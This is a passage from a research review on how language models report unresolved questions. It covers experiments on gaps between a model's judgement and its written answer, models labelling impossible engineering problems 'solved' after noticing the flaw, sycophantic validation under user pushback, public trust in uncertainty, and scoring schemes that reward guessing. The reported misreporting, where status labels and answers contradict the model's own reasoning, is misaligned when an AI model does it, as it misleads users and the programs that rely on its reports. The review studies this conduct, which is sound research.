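The problem doesn't seem to go away as models improve. Zyskind gave 22 models the same 120 questions and papers and compared their results with a public index of model capability. More capable models judged more accurately (rank correlation +0.65) but also had larger reporting gaps (+0.81). Part of the second correlation arises because a model that wrongly judges open questions to be studied can't have a large reporting gap. Among the 16 current models, which all judge fairly well, that correlation was weaker, at +0.59.

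Arithmetic doesn't explain everything, though, because the more capable models also gave fewer plainly open answers on the 40 questions from accepted papers, with a correlation of −0.75. The cause is still unknown. The link between capability and the gap barely changed when Zyskind allowed for stronger models remembering more papers, which could have made them hedge more.

### Building the answer from the judgement

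A simple remedy is to have the model state its judgement first. When every system was given the same papers, this raised the share of answers that plainly presented the question as open only from 52% to 63%. The opening sentence matched the model's separate judgement 91% of the time, but the paragraphs after it still described earlier papers as having answered much of the question. A reader who is told that a question is open, and then that three papers have nearly answered it, may reasonably believe the second claim.

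Zyskind's repair changes those later paragraphs too:

1. Ask the model for its yes-or-no judgement in a separate session.
2. Have it check each cited paper against the parts of the question, using the full text where possible.
3. Fill in a template that states the judgement, explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered, and lists the other papers as related work.

The model doesn't write the final answer, so it can't blur the result. In the same test, this raised the share of plainly open answers from 52% to 92%. For Astra, with its original search results, the share rose from 8% to 95%.

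The second step needs the full papers, since Astra's share reached only 62% with abstracts alone. The repair also copies any mistake in the judgement. Fable wrongly classed 18% of the questions as studied when it had the shared papers, and its rebuilt answers repeated all of those errors. An assistant that states wrong judgements plainly could do more harm than one that hedges, so the repair suits models that already judge well.

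A user without special software can get some of the benefit by rewording the request. In a smaller test with 30 open questions, Zyskind asked "Which published studies have addressed the following research question, and what did they find?" The share of answers that plainly called the question open rose from 3% to 80% for Astra and from 47% to 90% for Sonnet. Among the other wordings, "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest gaps, perhaps because it may lead the model to assess how original the idea is rather than whether anyone has tested it.

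It's less clear how much the repair would change what researchers do. Zyskind had other AI models, not human researchers, read the answers and advise on whether to pursue the project. After a plainly open answer, the models recommended explaining what the project would add to earlier work 23% of the time, compared with 84% after any other answer. They recommended dropping the project only once in 240 cases. When they read the rebuilt answers, one pair of models recommended an explanation 49% of the time, down from 52%, and another pair did so 39% of the time, down from 70%.

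### An impossible problem marked as solved

In Zyskind's experiment, the judgement and the ordinary answer came from different sessions. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, found the same mismatch within single replies. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair has a solution, and the other changes a value or an assumption so that the situation described can't exist. Every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn that a problem might be flawed.

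Calculations prove that the flawed versions are impossible, so these are not open questions. But they test whether a model reports what it has detected.

One problem describes a beam lying on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. Under the stated loads, the beam's left end would lift by 3.49 mm. The gauge reading for that end matches the lift in the valid version of the problem, but in the flawed version it shows the end 2.84 mm lower than before. Both GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction. GPT-6-Astra chose "cannot solve", while Claude Fable 5.1 set the gauge reading aside, solved the rest of the problem and chose "solved".

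Together, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, and 11 of them answered a corrected version of the problem. An engineer who read the whole reply would see the correction, but a program that read only the status would treat the numbers as a solution to the original problem. Eight of the 12 cases involved this kind of beam, where ignoring a gauge is a natural repair, so the pattern may be less common with other flaws.

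Yang and Wang then retested four Claude models with a form that offered "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect and a reason.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, original form | Flawed problems rejected, new form | Valid problems solved, original form | Valid problems solved, new form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
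| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The new form made nearly every flaw visible in the status, but three of the four models solved fewer valid problems with it. The form changed in several ways at once, so the word "flawed" may not account for all of the improvement. Single runs are also unreliable here. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in earlier runs with the original form, and then only 12 about a day later. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the model behind the service had changed or its answers vary that much.

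A developer whose assistant fills in forms for other software could add a status such as "no authority has decided this". Otherwise the assistant has to report an open question as "answered" or "failed". The developer should test the new status on settled questions, in case the model chooses it when an answer exists.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and Anthropic also uses it to train Claude. Under it, Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should not create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. A hedged answer that gives earlier papers too much credit would break the rule against false impressions even if each sentence were defensible.

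Another passage comes close to forbidding the reporting gap. In its final response, Claude should not act in a way that "contradicts or is discontinuous with a completed reasoning process". Yet the three Claude models in Zyskind's test had gaps of 30 to 57 points, and Fable 5.1 marked a problem as solved after explaining why it couldn't be. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the document.

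Under the constitution, Claude should offer balanced perspectives on contested matters where relevant and be cautious about promoting its own views. The constitution also condemns "epistemic cowardice", defined as giving "deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people". Together, these passages would allow Claude to estimate how a court will rule, provided it leaves users room to reach their own conclusions.

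Claude should also stay calibrated even when doing so conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. This is good advice for science, where an agency can change its website without any new findings. In law, an assistant also needs to distinguish between whether a ruling is correct and whether it is binding, a distinction the constitution's honesty section doesn't make. An assistant might have good reason to think that an appeals court misread the copyright statute, but the ruling still binds the trial courts below it, and the user needs to know that.

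OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) is more specific. It instructs the assistant to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake would have serious consequences. By default, the assistant should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless asked. When a topic has several serious viewpoints, it should present the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". That wording guards against false balance, though in law, which court adopted a view matters more than how many people accept it.

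The Spec lists several causes of uncertainty, including the model's limited knowledge, outdated information, unclear requests, limits inherent in the world, and predictions about the future. An undecided legal question fits none of these well. The examples of inherent limits include private information and what would have happened if history had gone differently, but a court could answer the business owner's question next month. Treating the question as a prediction captures the chance of winning but omits that no court has ruled. An unsolved mathematical conjecture would probably count as limited knowledge, along with known facts the model never learned.

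The Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This works for settled questions. For an open question, "nobody knows yet" could count as a confident right answer about the state of knowledge, or as no answer, which ranks below a hedged guess that turns out to be right. A developer who turned this ranking into a score would have to choose between these two readings, and the second would encourage guessing.

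One of the Spec's examples handles missing information well. In it, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The recommended reply separates what reports suggest from what the assistant infers, and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. The Spec rejects replies that state a reason as fact or dismiss the question as speculation.

A later update to the document, on August 18, 2026, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

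Neither the constitution's section on honesty nor the October Spec's section on uncertainty asks the assistant to say whether anyone else has the answer, when it last checked, or who could settle the matter. The Spec does suggest the phrase "If my information is up to date", from which the user can tell that time has passed but not how much.

### Two answers to the fair-use question

Suppose a New York company asks whether it may train a chatbot on books it has bought. An assistant could reply:

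> Courts have disagreed about whether training AI on copyrighted works can be fair use, and the law is changing quickly. Both sides have strong arguments. I'd suggest consulting a qualified attorney before proceeding.

Every sentence here is defensible, and AbstentionBench would probably count the reply as a successful abstention. But it would have been just as suitable a year earlier, and it fits a company in any state with any plan. The company can't tell whether a court has decided its case, which way the rulings lean, or what its lawyer could add. A more useful answer, using the rulings available on December 5, 2026, would be:

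> I found no ruling that settles this for New York as of December 5, 2026. The main case there, against OpenAI and Microsoft, was still undecided in the latest report I found, from November 2, and that decision wouldn't bind other judges. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, could settle the point there, and the Supreme Court or Congress could settle it nationally. Two California trial judges ruled for developers in 2025. One held that training on books was fair use. The other ruled for Meta largely because the authors had shown too little harm to their market, and he warned that such training would often be illegal. In September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against a company that had used a competitor's legal summaries to build a search tool. That ruling binds trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but the judges said it wasn't a generative AI case.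 None of these rulings binds a New York court. I'd guess from these few rulings that you would be slightly more likely to win than to lose, but a lawyer could reasonably disagree. My developer has also been sued over AI training, so I suggest reading the rulings yourself. You don't need to rely on fair use for books that the copyright owners license to you for training, so for now I'd license what you can, keep proof of purchase for the rest, and avoid pirated copies. I'd also ask a lawyer what losing would cost you before you start, and check again when the New York judge rules.

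The answer opens with the status and the date, using the older date for the New York case because the evidence stops there. It then states what each nearby ruling leaves undecided, as Zyskind's template does for the closest paper. Without those limits, a company reading about two wins for developers in the second paragraph might conclude that the question was nearly closed, despite the status given in the first.

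The limits also show that some rulings carry more weight than others, which a reader couldn't tell from "strong arguments on both sides" or a count of two wins to one.

The answer states the estimate separately from the status because the estimate could be wrong even if the status is right. Another reader of the same rulings might put the company's chances below 50%. The answer gives the estimate in words because OpenAI's default is to avoid percentages, but a company deciding how much money to set aside might well ask for a number. The assistant should then give one and repeat that it is an estimate.

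Many people would want a shorter answer than this. For someone who is only curious, the status, the date and a sentence on which way the rulings lean would be enough. A company about to spend money also needs the rest, especially the advice on what to do before a court decides.

### When the user disagrees

The company's manager might object that training is obviously fair use and that the assistant is being too timid. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, respond to objections of this kind. They asked the models 210 questions about health, law, science and other subjects, then challenged each answer in several ways, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false", without offering new evidence.

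The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18% and abandoned it in 15%. They rarely replaced it with a different one. The abandonment rate ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. But the models validated the user in 85% of replies, for example with praise or an apology. In 59% of the replies with an explicit apology, the model still kept its claim. A user who reads "You're right, I apologise" may not notice that the answer hasn't changed.

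When users challenged legal advice, 49% of replies referred them to an outside expert or source. If the question is still open, merely referring the user to a lawyer wrongly suggests that the lawyer has the answer.

Alnasser and colleagues didn't test claims that a question is open. Some of the original answers may also have been wrong, so keeping a claim isn't always right. The percentages are approximate, because a model did the labelling, and both it and a second human annotator agreed with the first annotator on only about 70% of the labels for what happened to the claim.

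Under OpenAI's October 2025 Spec, the assistant should not change its stance "solely to agree with the user". For an open question, this means it should keep saying "no court has decided this" however much the manager insists. Neither the manager's confidence nor a good argument creates a ruling, though a good argument may be a reason to revise the estimate. If the manager points out that the company's chatbot will never compete with the books, the assistant could raise its estimate of the company's chances and explain why, while still describing the question as undecided. Suttle and Lillis found that some models changed their verdict after reading one side's argument, so an assistant that doesn't separate its estimate from the legal status might report a persuasive argument as settled law.

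Users may also demand a definite answer. In one of the Spec's examples, a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, and in the approved reply the assistant flips an imaginary coin that lands on yes. This would be a poor way to advise the company, though it may be harmless in a debate about values. The assistant already has an estimate, so it can reply, "Probably yes, but no New York court has decided it."

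The assistant should change a question's status when the user provides new evidence that proves reliable. A single decision is enough to refute a claim that no ruling exists. If the manager says that the New York judge ruled yesterday, the assistant should look for the decision, read it, and check whether it covers books that the developer bought, rather than defend its earlier search or take his word for it.

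## How people take "nobody knows"

The New York company learns from the longer answer that no ruling settles its question, that judges elsewhere have reached different results, and roughly what its chances are. People may react differently to each of these. Most of the evidence comes from research on science communication, in which people read a news story or statistic, with or without a statement of uncertainty, then rate how much they believe it and trust its source.

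### Ranges, vague caveats and "experts disagree"

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the figure with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Only the vague sentence significantly lowered trust in the figure, which averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale with no uncertainty mentioned, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence.

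The next table pools the four online experiments. It shows how much each group differed from people who saw no uncertainty, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| | Range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | About 0 | −0.21 |

About 65% of the time, a randomly chosen person from the group that read the vague sentence would trust the figure less than a randomly chosen person from the group that saw no uncertainty. For the group that saw the range, it would be about 54%, where 50% means no effect.

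The vague sentence may do more damage because readers have to guess how far off the figure could be. The word "estimated" is even vaguer. It didn't lower trust, but it failed as a warning because people who saw it didn't think the figure was any less certain. On the BBC website, readers noticed when an unemployment rate of 3.9% came with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%, and they trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

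An assistant can give a range when an open question is about a quantity, such as how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, but not when it is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a business owner would keep her privilege. A probability might serve a similar purpose there, though these experiments didn't test that.

They didn't test disagreement among experts either. Gustafson and Rice did, in a 2019 experiment with 2,247 people in the United States. Each person read an invented news article reporting that climate change, laws on labelling genetically modified food, or vibrating machinery was harming farmers. Depending on the version, the article also said that much was still unknown, gave a range of 5% to 22%, said that future research might change the finding, reported that some experts disagreed, or mentioned no uncertainty.

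For climate change, saying that experts disagree lowered belief in the claim by 0.20 standard deviations and the credibility of the source by 0.25, compared with the article that expressed no uncertainty. Saying "much is still unknown" had no significant effect on either. For the food-labelling laws, no version made a reliable difference. For machinery, the source seemed less credible after "some experts disagree" than after any of the other three statements of uncertainty.

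*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants, published in 48 articles and chapters. Seventeen of those publications reported negative effects from disagreement, such as lower belief or credibility. The review concludes that disagreement never had a positive effect and that ranges and probabilities never had a negative one, but its own table includes an exception to each. In one set of experiments, conflicting views made scientific knowledge seem more certain, and in another, a range made the source seem more trustworthy but less expert. Admitted gaps in knowledge, the closest match to "nobody knows yet", had positive effects in six publications and negative ones in seven.

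A count like this doesn't show how large the effects are. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) averaged results from 43 articles. Admitting a gap in knowledge raised credibility (d = 0.09) and had no significant effect on attitudes. Disagreement made attitudes less favorable (d = −0.12) but had no significant effect on credibility. Ranges and similar expressions also made attitudes less favorable (d = −0.15), though this average comes from only three experiments. All of these effects are small, and the gain in credibility is barely distinguishable from zero.

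So "experts disagree" seems to have a somewhat more negative effect on readers than "nobody knows yet", but that isn't a reason for an assistant to hide a disagreement. In the 2019 experiment, the article also reported that some scientists thought climate change was not causing the harm to farmers. A reader who believed the claim less after learning that was responding sensibly to what looked like contrary evidence. Some of the "negative" results in the review show only that people thought scientists were less certain, which is what a report of disagreement is meant to convey. If the question is open, lower confidence in any one answer suggests that the reader has understood.

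An assistant's wording should match the reason a question is unresolved. Saying "experts disagree" about a question nobody has studied is inaccurate, and may also make the experts seem less credible because of a dispute they aren't having.

### Preferring the speaker who admits ignorance

People sometimes prefer an admission of ignorance to a confident answer. *The better part of not knowing* (Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil, 2015) tested when they do. Just over 100 children aged about 5 to 10 and 53 adults saw pairs of supposed experts answer 16 questions. Half had a knowable answer, such as the number of keys on a piano, and half asked about something nobody could count, such as the leaves in Yellowstone National Park. One expert always gave an exact number, and the other replied, "I don't know because it is not possible to answer that question precisely." Participants then chose which expert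 they thought was better.

| Group | Chose the expert who admitted ignorance, on unknowable questions |
|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 28% |
| First grade | 27% |
| Second and third grades | 47% |
| Fourth to sixth grades | 74% |
| Adults | 90% |

On the knowable questions, every age group favoured the expert who gave the number. Adults therefore rewarded modesty only when they could see that the other expert was claiming to know something that can't be known.

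Young children partly shared that insight but didn't act on it. In a second experiment, 55 children aged 5 to 8 first rated how hard facts would be to find out. They could tell the knowable facts from the unknowable ones, but still didn't reject the expert who gave exact answers to the unknowable questions. The longer journal version, *The better part of not knowing* (2016), adds an experiment about predictions of the future, which found the same pattern.

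In *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?* (2025), Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues replaced the human experts with smart speakers. They asked 124 children aged 5 to 12 and 115 of their parents to choose between a speaker that gave an exact answer and one that admitted ignorance in the same words as Kominsky's expert. Parents preferred the admission for unknowable questions about both numbers and the future. Children mostly preferred it from about age 8 for questions about the future, but not until about age 10 for questions about numbers, possibly because they expect a computer to be good at counting.

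Children familiar with voice assistants were more likely to accept an exact answer to an unanswerable question, especially the older ones. The study can't show whether familiarity teaches children to expect an answer to everything, because it didn't control which families owned the devices. More than half of the parents had a graduate or professional degree, so other families might respond differently.

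Both experiments made the choice easy for adults, because someone who claims to have counted every leaf in a national park is obviously wrong. But a confident "yes, you would keep your privilege" sounds plausible, and a business owner can't tell from it that no court has ruled. The admission of ignorance in the experiments also came with a reason and concerned things that can't be known, whereas an open question may be answered next month. The 90% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for an assistant that reports an open legal question. Giving the reason probably helps, but neither experiment included an "I don't know" without one.

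*Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment by Tenney and colleagues in which two witnesses accused different people of hitting a ball through a window. One witness was sure of everything, while the other was unsure about the colour of the ball. Adults at first tended to believe the witness who was always sure. After learning that both had been wrong about the colour, they switched to the one who had admitted doubt. Children of 5 and 6 didn't switch, and neither did adults doing another mental task at the same time.

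Birch and colleagues' experiments with 662 children aged 3 to 12 suggest that people learn to spot unjustified confidence well before they learn to value justified doubt. From about age 4, children preferred a confident person who had reason to be confident over one who didn't. But even 7- and 8-year-olds showed no preference between a hesitant person who had good reason to hesitate and one who didn't.

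Adults in the witness experiment learned within minutes who had been overconfident, but with an open question that could take years. In the meantime, an assistant that invents an answer may seem more reliable than one that truthfully says nobody knows.

### "I'm not sure" and "it is not known"

Kim and colleagues came close to comparing these two expressions in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). They had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had effects in the same direction, but these were weaker and not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two wordings differ in effect, because a significant effect and a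 non-significant one can be close in size.

The experiment also didn't compare "I don't know" with "nobody knows yet" on open questions. Each phrase it tested introduced an answer, and the medical questions had correct answers, so in both cases the user's best response was to check elsewhere. A direct test would use open questions and measure whether people who read "nobody knows yet" stop looking for an answer that doesn't exist.

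Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how well people judge a model's accuracy from its explanations. People generally overestimated it, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's own confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. The study used questions that had answers, but a longer explanation might also make an open question look more settled.

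People may also apply "unknown" more widely than the speaker intends. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, re-analysed answers that Davoodi and Lombrozo had collected for a 2022 paper. The 1,004 people in the analysis rated, from 1 to 7, their confidence in a scientific or religious belief they held. They then estimated how confident they would be if a trusted expert who shared the belief called the mechanism behind it "unknown" or "a mystery".

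Average confidence in scientific beliefs started at 5.93 and fell by 1.00 point after "unknown" and 1.13 after "mystery". For religious beliefs, it started at 5.39 and fell by 0.61 after either word. The choice of word made little difference. The fall for scientific beliefs was large, given that the expert still held the belief and had only admitted not knowing how it worked.

People were predicting their own reactions, and their real reactions may be milder. The study also had no comparison group that gave a second rating without hearing from an expert. But the result suggests that an assistant should state what is settled before what isn't. For example, general anaesthetics reliably cause unconsciousness, but doctors don't fully understand how. A patient told only that "nobody knows how it works" might wrongly doubt that the drugs are reliable.

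Guan also prompted six language models to answer as the same people. After the phrase "a mystery", the models' confidence in religious beliefs hardly changed, whereas the real people's fell. This is a reason for caution about simulated readers such as those in Zyskind's experiment.

### Manufactured doubt and false certainty

Tobacco companies spent decades presenting the harms of smoking as unsettled, and opponents of climate policy have used the same tactic. An assistant that readily reports open questions could give such campaigns true statements to quote out of context.

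Hearing how much experts agree or disagree can polarise people who already hold different opinions. Gustafson and Rice's review describes an experiment by Nan and Daily in which a report of scientific disagreement about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents less so. In another, by Aklin and Urpelainen, telling people that more experts agreed about an environmental policy raised support among those who trusted scientists and lowered it among those who didn't. But when van der Bles and colleagues gave people uncertain immigration figures, those for and against immigration reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way.

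There are also ways to limit the damage. In two climate experiments cited in the review, with 714 and 2,167 people, claims of disagreement made scientists seem more divided than they are, but warning people about the misleading tactic beforehand removed the effect. In a study of 197 students, also cited there, a hedged statement about vaccines and autism that came with the true weight of the evidence made scientists seem more certain and less divided.

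But false certainty can also seriously harm the person who relies on it. If an assistant had assured Heppner that his chats with Claude were privileged, he would have had no reason to stop writing down his defence strategy. The measured harm from admitting uncertainty is usually a fraction of a standard deviation on a questionnaire. These harms can't be compared directly, and a small loss of trust in vaccines across millions of people could lead to deaths. But vaccine safety and human-caused warming are settled on the points these campaigns dispute, and the doubt does harm because it is false. An assistant that checks whether a question is open, and states clearly which part is, is much less useful to a campaign than one that hedges about everything.

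Nearly all of these experiments tested people right after they had read a single message, so they don't measure the trust a source loses later, when a confident answer turns out to be wrong. The witness experiment suggests this loss can be large enough to reverse people's preference.

### Law and regulation

None of the experiments described here involved an unresolved legal or regulatory question. The article about food-labelling laws came closest, but it was about how the laws affect farmers, not what the laws require. A developer therefore can't use the effect sizes above to estimate how much trust an assistant would lose by reporting that no court has ruled.

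The effects may be weaker in law. People expect lawyers to disagree, since each side in a lawsuit hires one, so "courts are divided" may not make judges look incompetent the way "experts disagree" can for scientists. But readers might take "no court has decided this" or "the agency has not issued a rule" as permission.

To find out, researchers could give business owners the question about privilege with one of several replies, such as "I don't know", "no court has decided this", "courts disagree" or "you would probably keep it, but no court has decided". Besides collecting trust ratings, they would need to record whether the owners then pasted in the lawyer's advice, kept it out, or paid someone to look for a ruling that doesn't exist.

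## Training the behaviour

An assistant's habit of guessing comes partly from how developers score it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. Any guess that might be right then scores higher on average than "I don't know". For example, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns an average of 0.05 points.

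Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some credit, but possibly less than it gave a passable answer containing invented facts. They argue that adding a few tests for invented facts won't change much while the main tests developers compete on still reward guessing. *Nature* published a later version of the argument as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

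*Beyond "I Don't Know"* trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems that all had answers. The model's accuracy on olympiad maths hardly changed (72.3% to 72.7%), but its F1 score for recognising maths problems with a missing condition fell from 68.6 to 21.4. This fits AbstentionBench's finding that reasoning training reduces abstention.

The incentive is even worse for open questions. A test scored on accuracy needs an answer key, so it includes only settled questions, and "nobody knows yet" is always wrong. A model trained only on such tests would never be rewarded for that answer.

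### What a wrong answer should cost

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − k(1 − p)

The expected score from answering is above 0 only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3, and 90% with a penalty of 9. Some exams for people also penalise wrong answers, including India's JEE for engineering colleges and older versions of the American SAT.

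Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake could do, but that harm depends on the application and the user. If the instructions state the threshold, developers don't have to agree on one level of caution, and the same model can guess freely in a pub quiz but decline to answer when it is unsure about an appeal deadline.

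This rule still gives "I don't know" a score of 0 whether the model failed to learn a fact or the question can't be answered. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that some real-world questions are unanswerable however capable the model is. To teach a model the difference, a developer would have to score "nobody knows yet" as a separate claim that can be right or wrong.

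As an illustration, suppose a correct claim that a question is open earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 2. If a model's evidence makes it 70% likely that the question is open, the claim is worth

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.1

That is slightly higher than the 0 for "I don't know". A definite answer can be right only if the question is settled, so it has at most a 30% chance. With the same penalty, its expected score is at most 0.3 − 0.7 × 2 = −1.1.

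At 60%, the claim would score −0.2 on average, so "I don't know" would be the better reply. A search could make the claim more likely to be right. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 questions were open, and a search found 32 of the 40 existing answers. A model that gave those 32 answers and called the other 68 questions open would score 32 + 60 − (8 × 2) = 76 points. Saying "I don't know" to all 100 would score zero, so the scheme rewards checking first.

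A penalty of 2 for a false "nobody knows" is probably too low when the question is about an appeal deadline, since the error could lose someone the case. With a penalty of 9, the model would need to be 90% confident that the question is open before saying so. If a question starts out 20% likely to be open, and a search that would find 95% of existing answers finds nothing, that probability rises to only 83%. The model should then say "I don't know" and tell the user where to look.

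### Learning from examples

Developers can also give a model good answers to imitate instead of scoring its attempts, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Amayuelas and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 models this way in 2023, using the Known-Unknown Questions. They paired each known question with its answer, and each unknown one with a sentence beginning "The question may be unknown because", followed by the crowd worker's reason.

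Training raised Llama-2-13B-Chat's F1 score for expressing doubt about the right questions from 0.545 to 0.788, slightly above the 0.762 that GPT-4 scored without such training. The 7-billion-parameter chat model stayed at 0.742. A few hundred examples produced most of the change in the models that improved.

However, the 13B chat model's accuracy on known questions fell from 33% to 22%. Amayuelas and colleagues call such drops slight, but this one cut the model's correct answers by a third. They suggest that the model may have begun to express doubt about questions it could answer. These models are long out of date, but a model could still learn to express doubt without learning which questions warrant it.

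Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, had models write most of their own training examples, with explanations:

1. People write 20 pairs of similar questions, one answerable and one not. One pair asks what fruit, or what animal, sits on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy. (It's a fruit.)
2. The model rewrites 5,568 ordinary questions in the same way.
3. The model sees the original question and the type of flaw, and writes a reply that explains what is wrong with the new one.
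4. The model scores how much each new question and reply differ from the original pair, and the team discards those that differ too little.
5. The team trains the model on the rest, then repeats the process with the improved model.

After three rounds, LLaMA-2 7B's F1 score for detecting unanswerable questions rose from 0.43 to 0.63 on one test set and from 0.33 to 0.74 on another. Its score for identifying why a question is unanswerable rose less, from about 0.31 to 0.40 on both sets, which makes it less useful for separating open questions from other unanswerable ones.

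The four types of flawed question were incomplete questions, ambiguous questions, incorrect questions and questions about the future. Unsolved problems weren't among them, and the method couldn't easily add them. A model can make a question vague by deleting a detail, but to turn a question about a statute into one that no court has decided, it would need to know which points the courts have decided, and that is the skill the training is supposed to teach.

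### Rewarding stated confidence

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model's stated confidence more honest. The model gives an answer and a confidence p. Its reward is 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong.

Suppose an assistant's answers to a certain kind of question are right 70% of the time. Claiming 100% confidence would earn an average reward of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.40. Claiming 50% would earn 0.45, and claiming 70% would earn 0.49, the highest possible. In general, the assistant earns the most by stating its true chance of being right. The highest average reward it can earn is the square of that chance, so it also earns more by getting more answers right.

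Training cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy went from 34.5% to 35.8%. But this kind of training doesn't always preserve accuracy. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* tested an algebraically identical reward on competition maths, and the model's accuracy peaked early and then declined while its calibration kept improving.

No definite answer to an open question can earn this reward. A model does best by stating 0% confidence, which scores 0. The same is true of a settled question that it has no chance of answering correctly. The training can therefore teach a model to doubt its answers to both kinds of question, but not to distinguish between them.

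Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert a warning marker into its reasoning when it became uncertain. A correct answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it, so using the marker raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. In one test where the marker could trigger a search, the system sent 88% of the model's wrong answers to the search, up from 15% before training. Across six datasets, the model marked 59% of its wrong answers. A marker like this could prompt an assistant to check whether anyone else has the answer.

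### Rewarding the reason for not answering

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* rewarded models for naming the source of their uncertainty. Its 5,000 training examples were made from maths problems, some unchanged, some rewritten to be too hard for the model, and some with a necessary condition removed. A correct answer or a correct label earned +1. A model that blamed its own limits when it should have solved the problem earned 0, and every other response earned −1. The table shows F1 scores before and after this training.

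| What the model had to recognise | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with a missing condition | 68.6 | 68.5 | 47.4 | 66.2 |
| Its own limits in maths | 23.3 | 53.5 | 18.7 | 60.8 |
| Unanswerable knowledge questions | 67.6 | 69.0 | 60.8 | 71.2 |
| Its own limits on knowledge questions | 7.6 | 20.7 | 35.6 | 54.1 |

Accuracy rose slightly for both models. The training contained only maths, so the gains on knowledge questions suggest that the models learned something more general than how to spot a deleted number. In one example, Qwen3-4B couldn't solve a problem about placing 2,500 kings on a chessboard, although the problem has an answer. Before training, it attributed the failure to the problem, and afterwards it correctly attributed the failure to its own limits.

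Of these methods, this one is the closest to what open questions require, because it rewards the model for correctly explaining why there is no answer. But a developer would have to add a label for "nobody knows", and deleting conditions from maths problems can't produce examples of it.

### Why a model may stop trying

A reward for not answering can also produce unwanted behaviour. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* gives 1 point for success, 0 for an error, and an amount c in between for a safe fallback such as "I don't know". An attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above c, which is the same threshold rule on a different scale. A c of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3.

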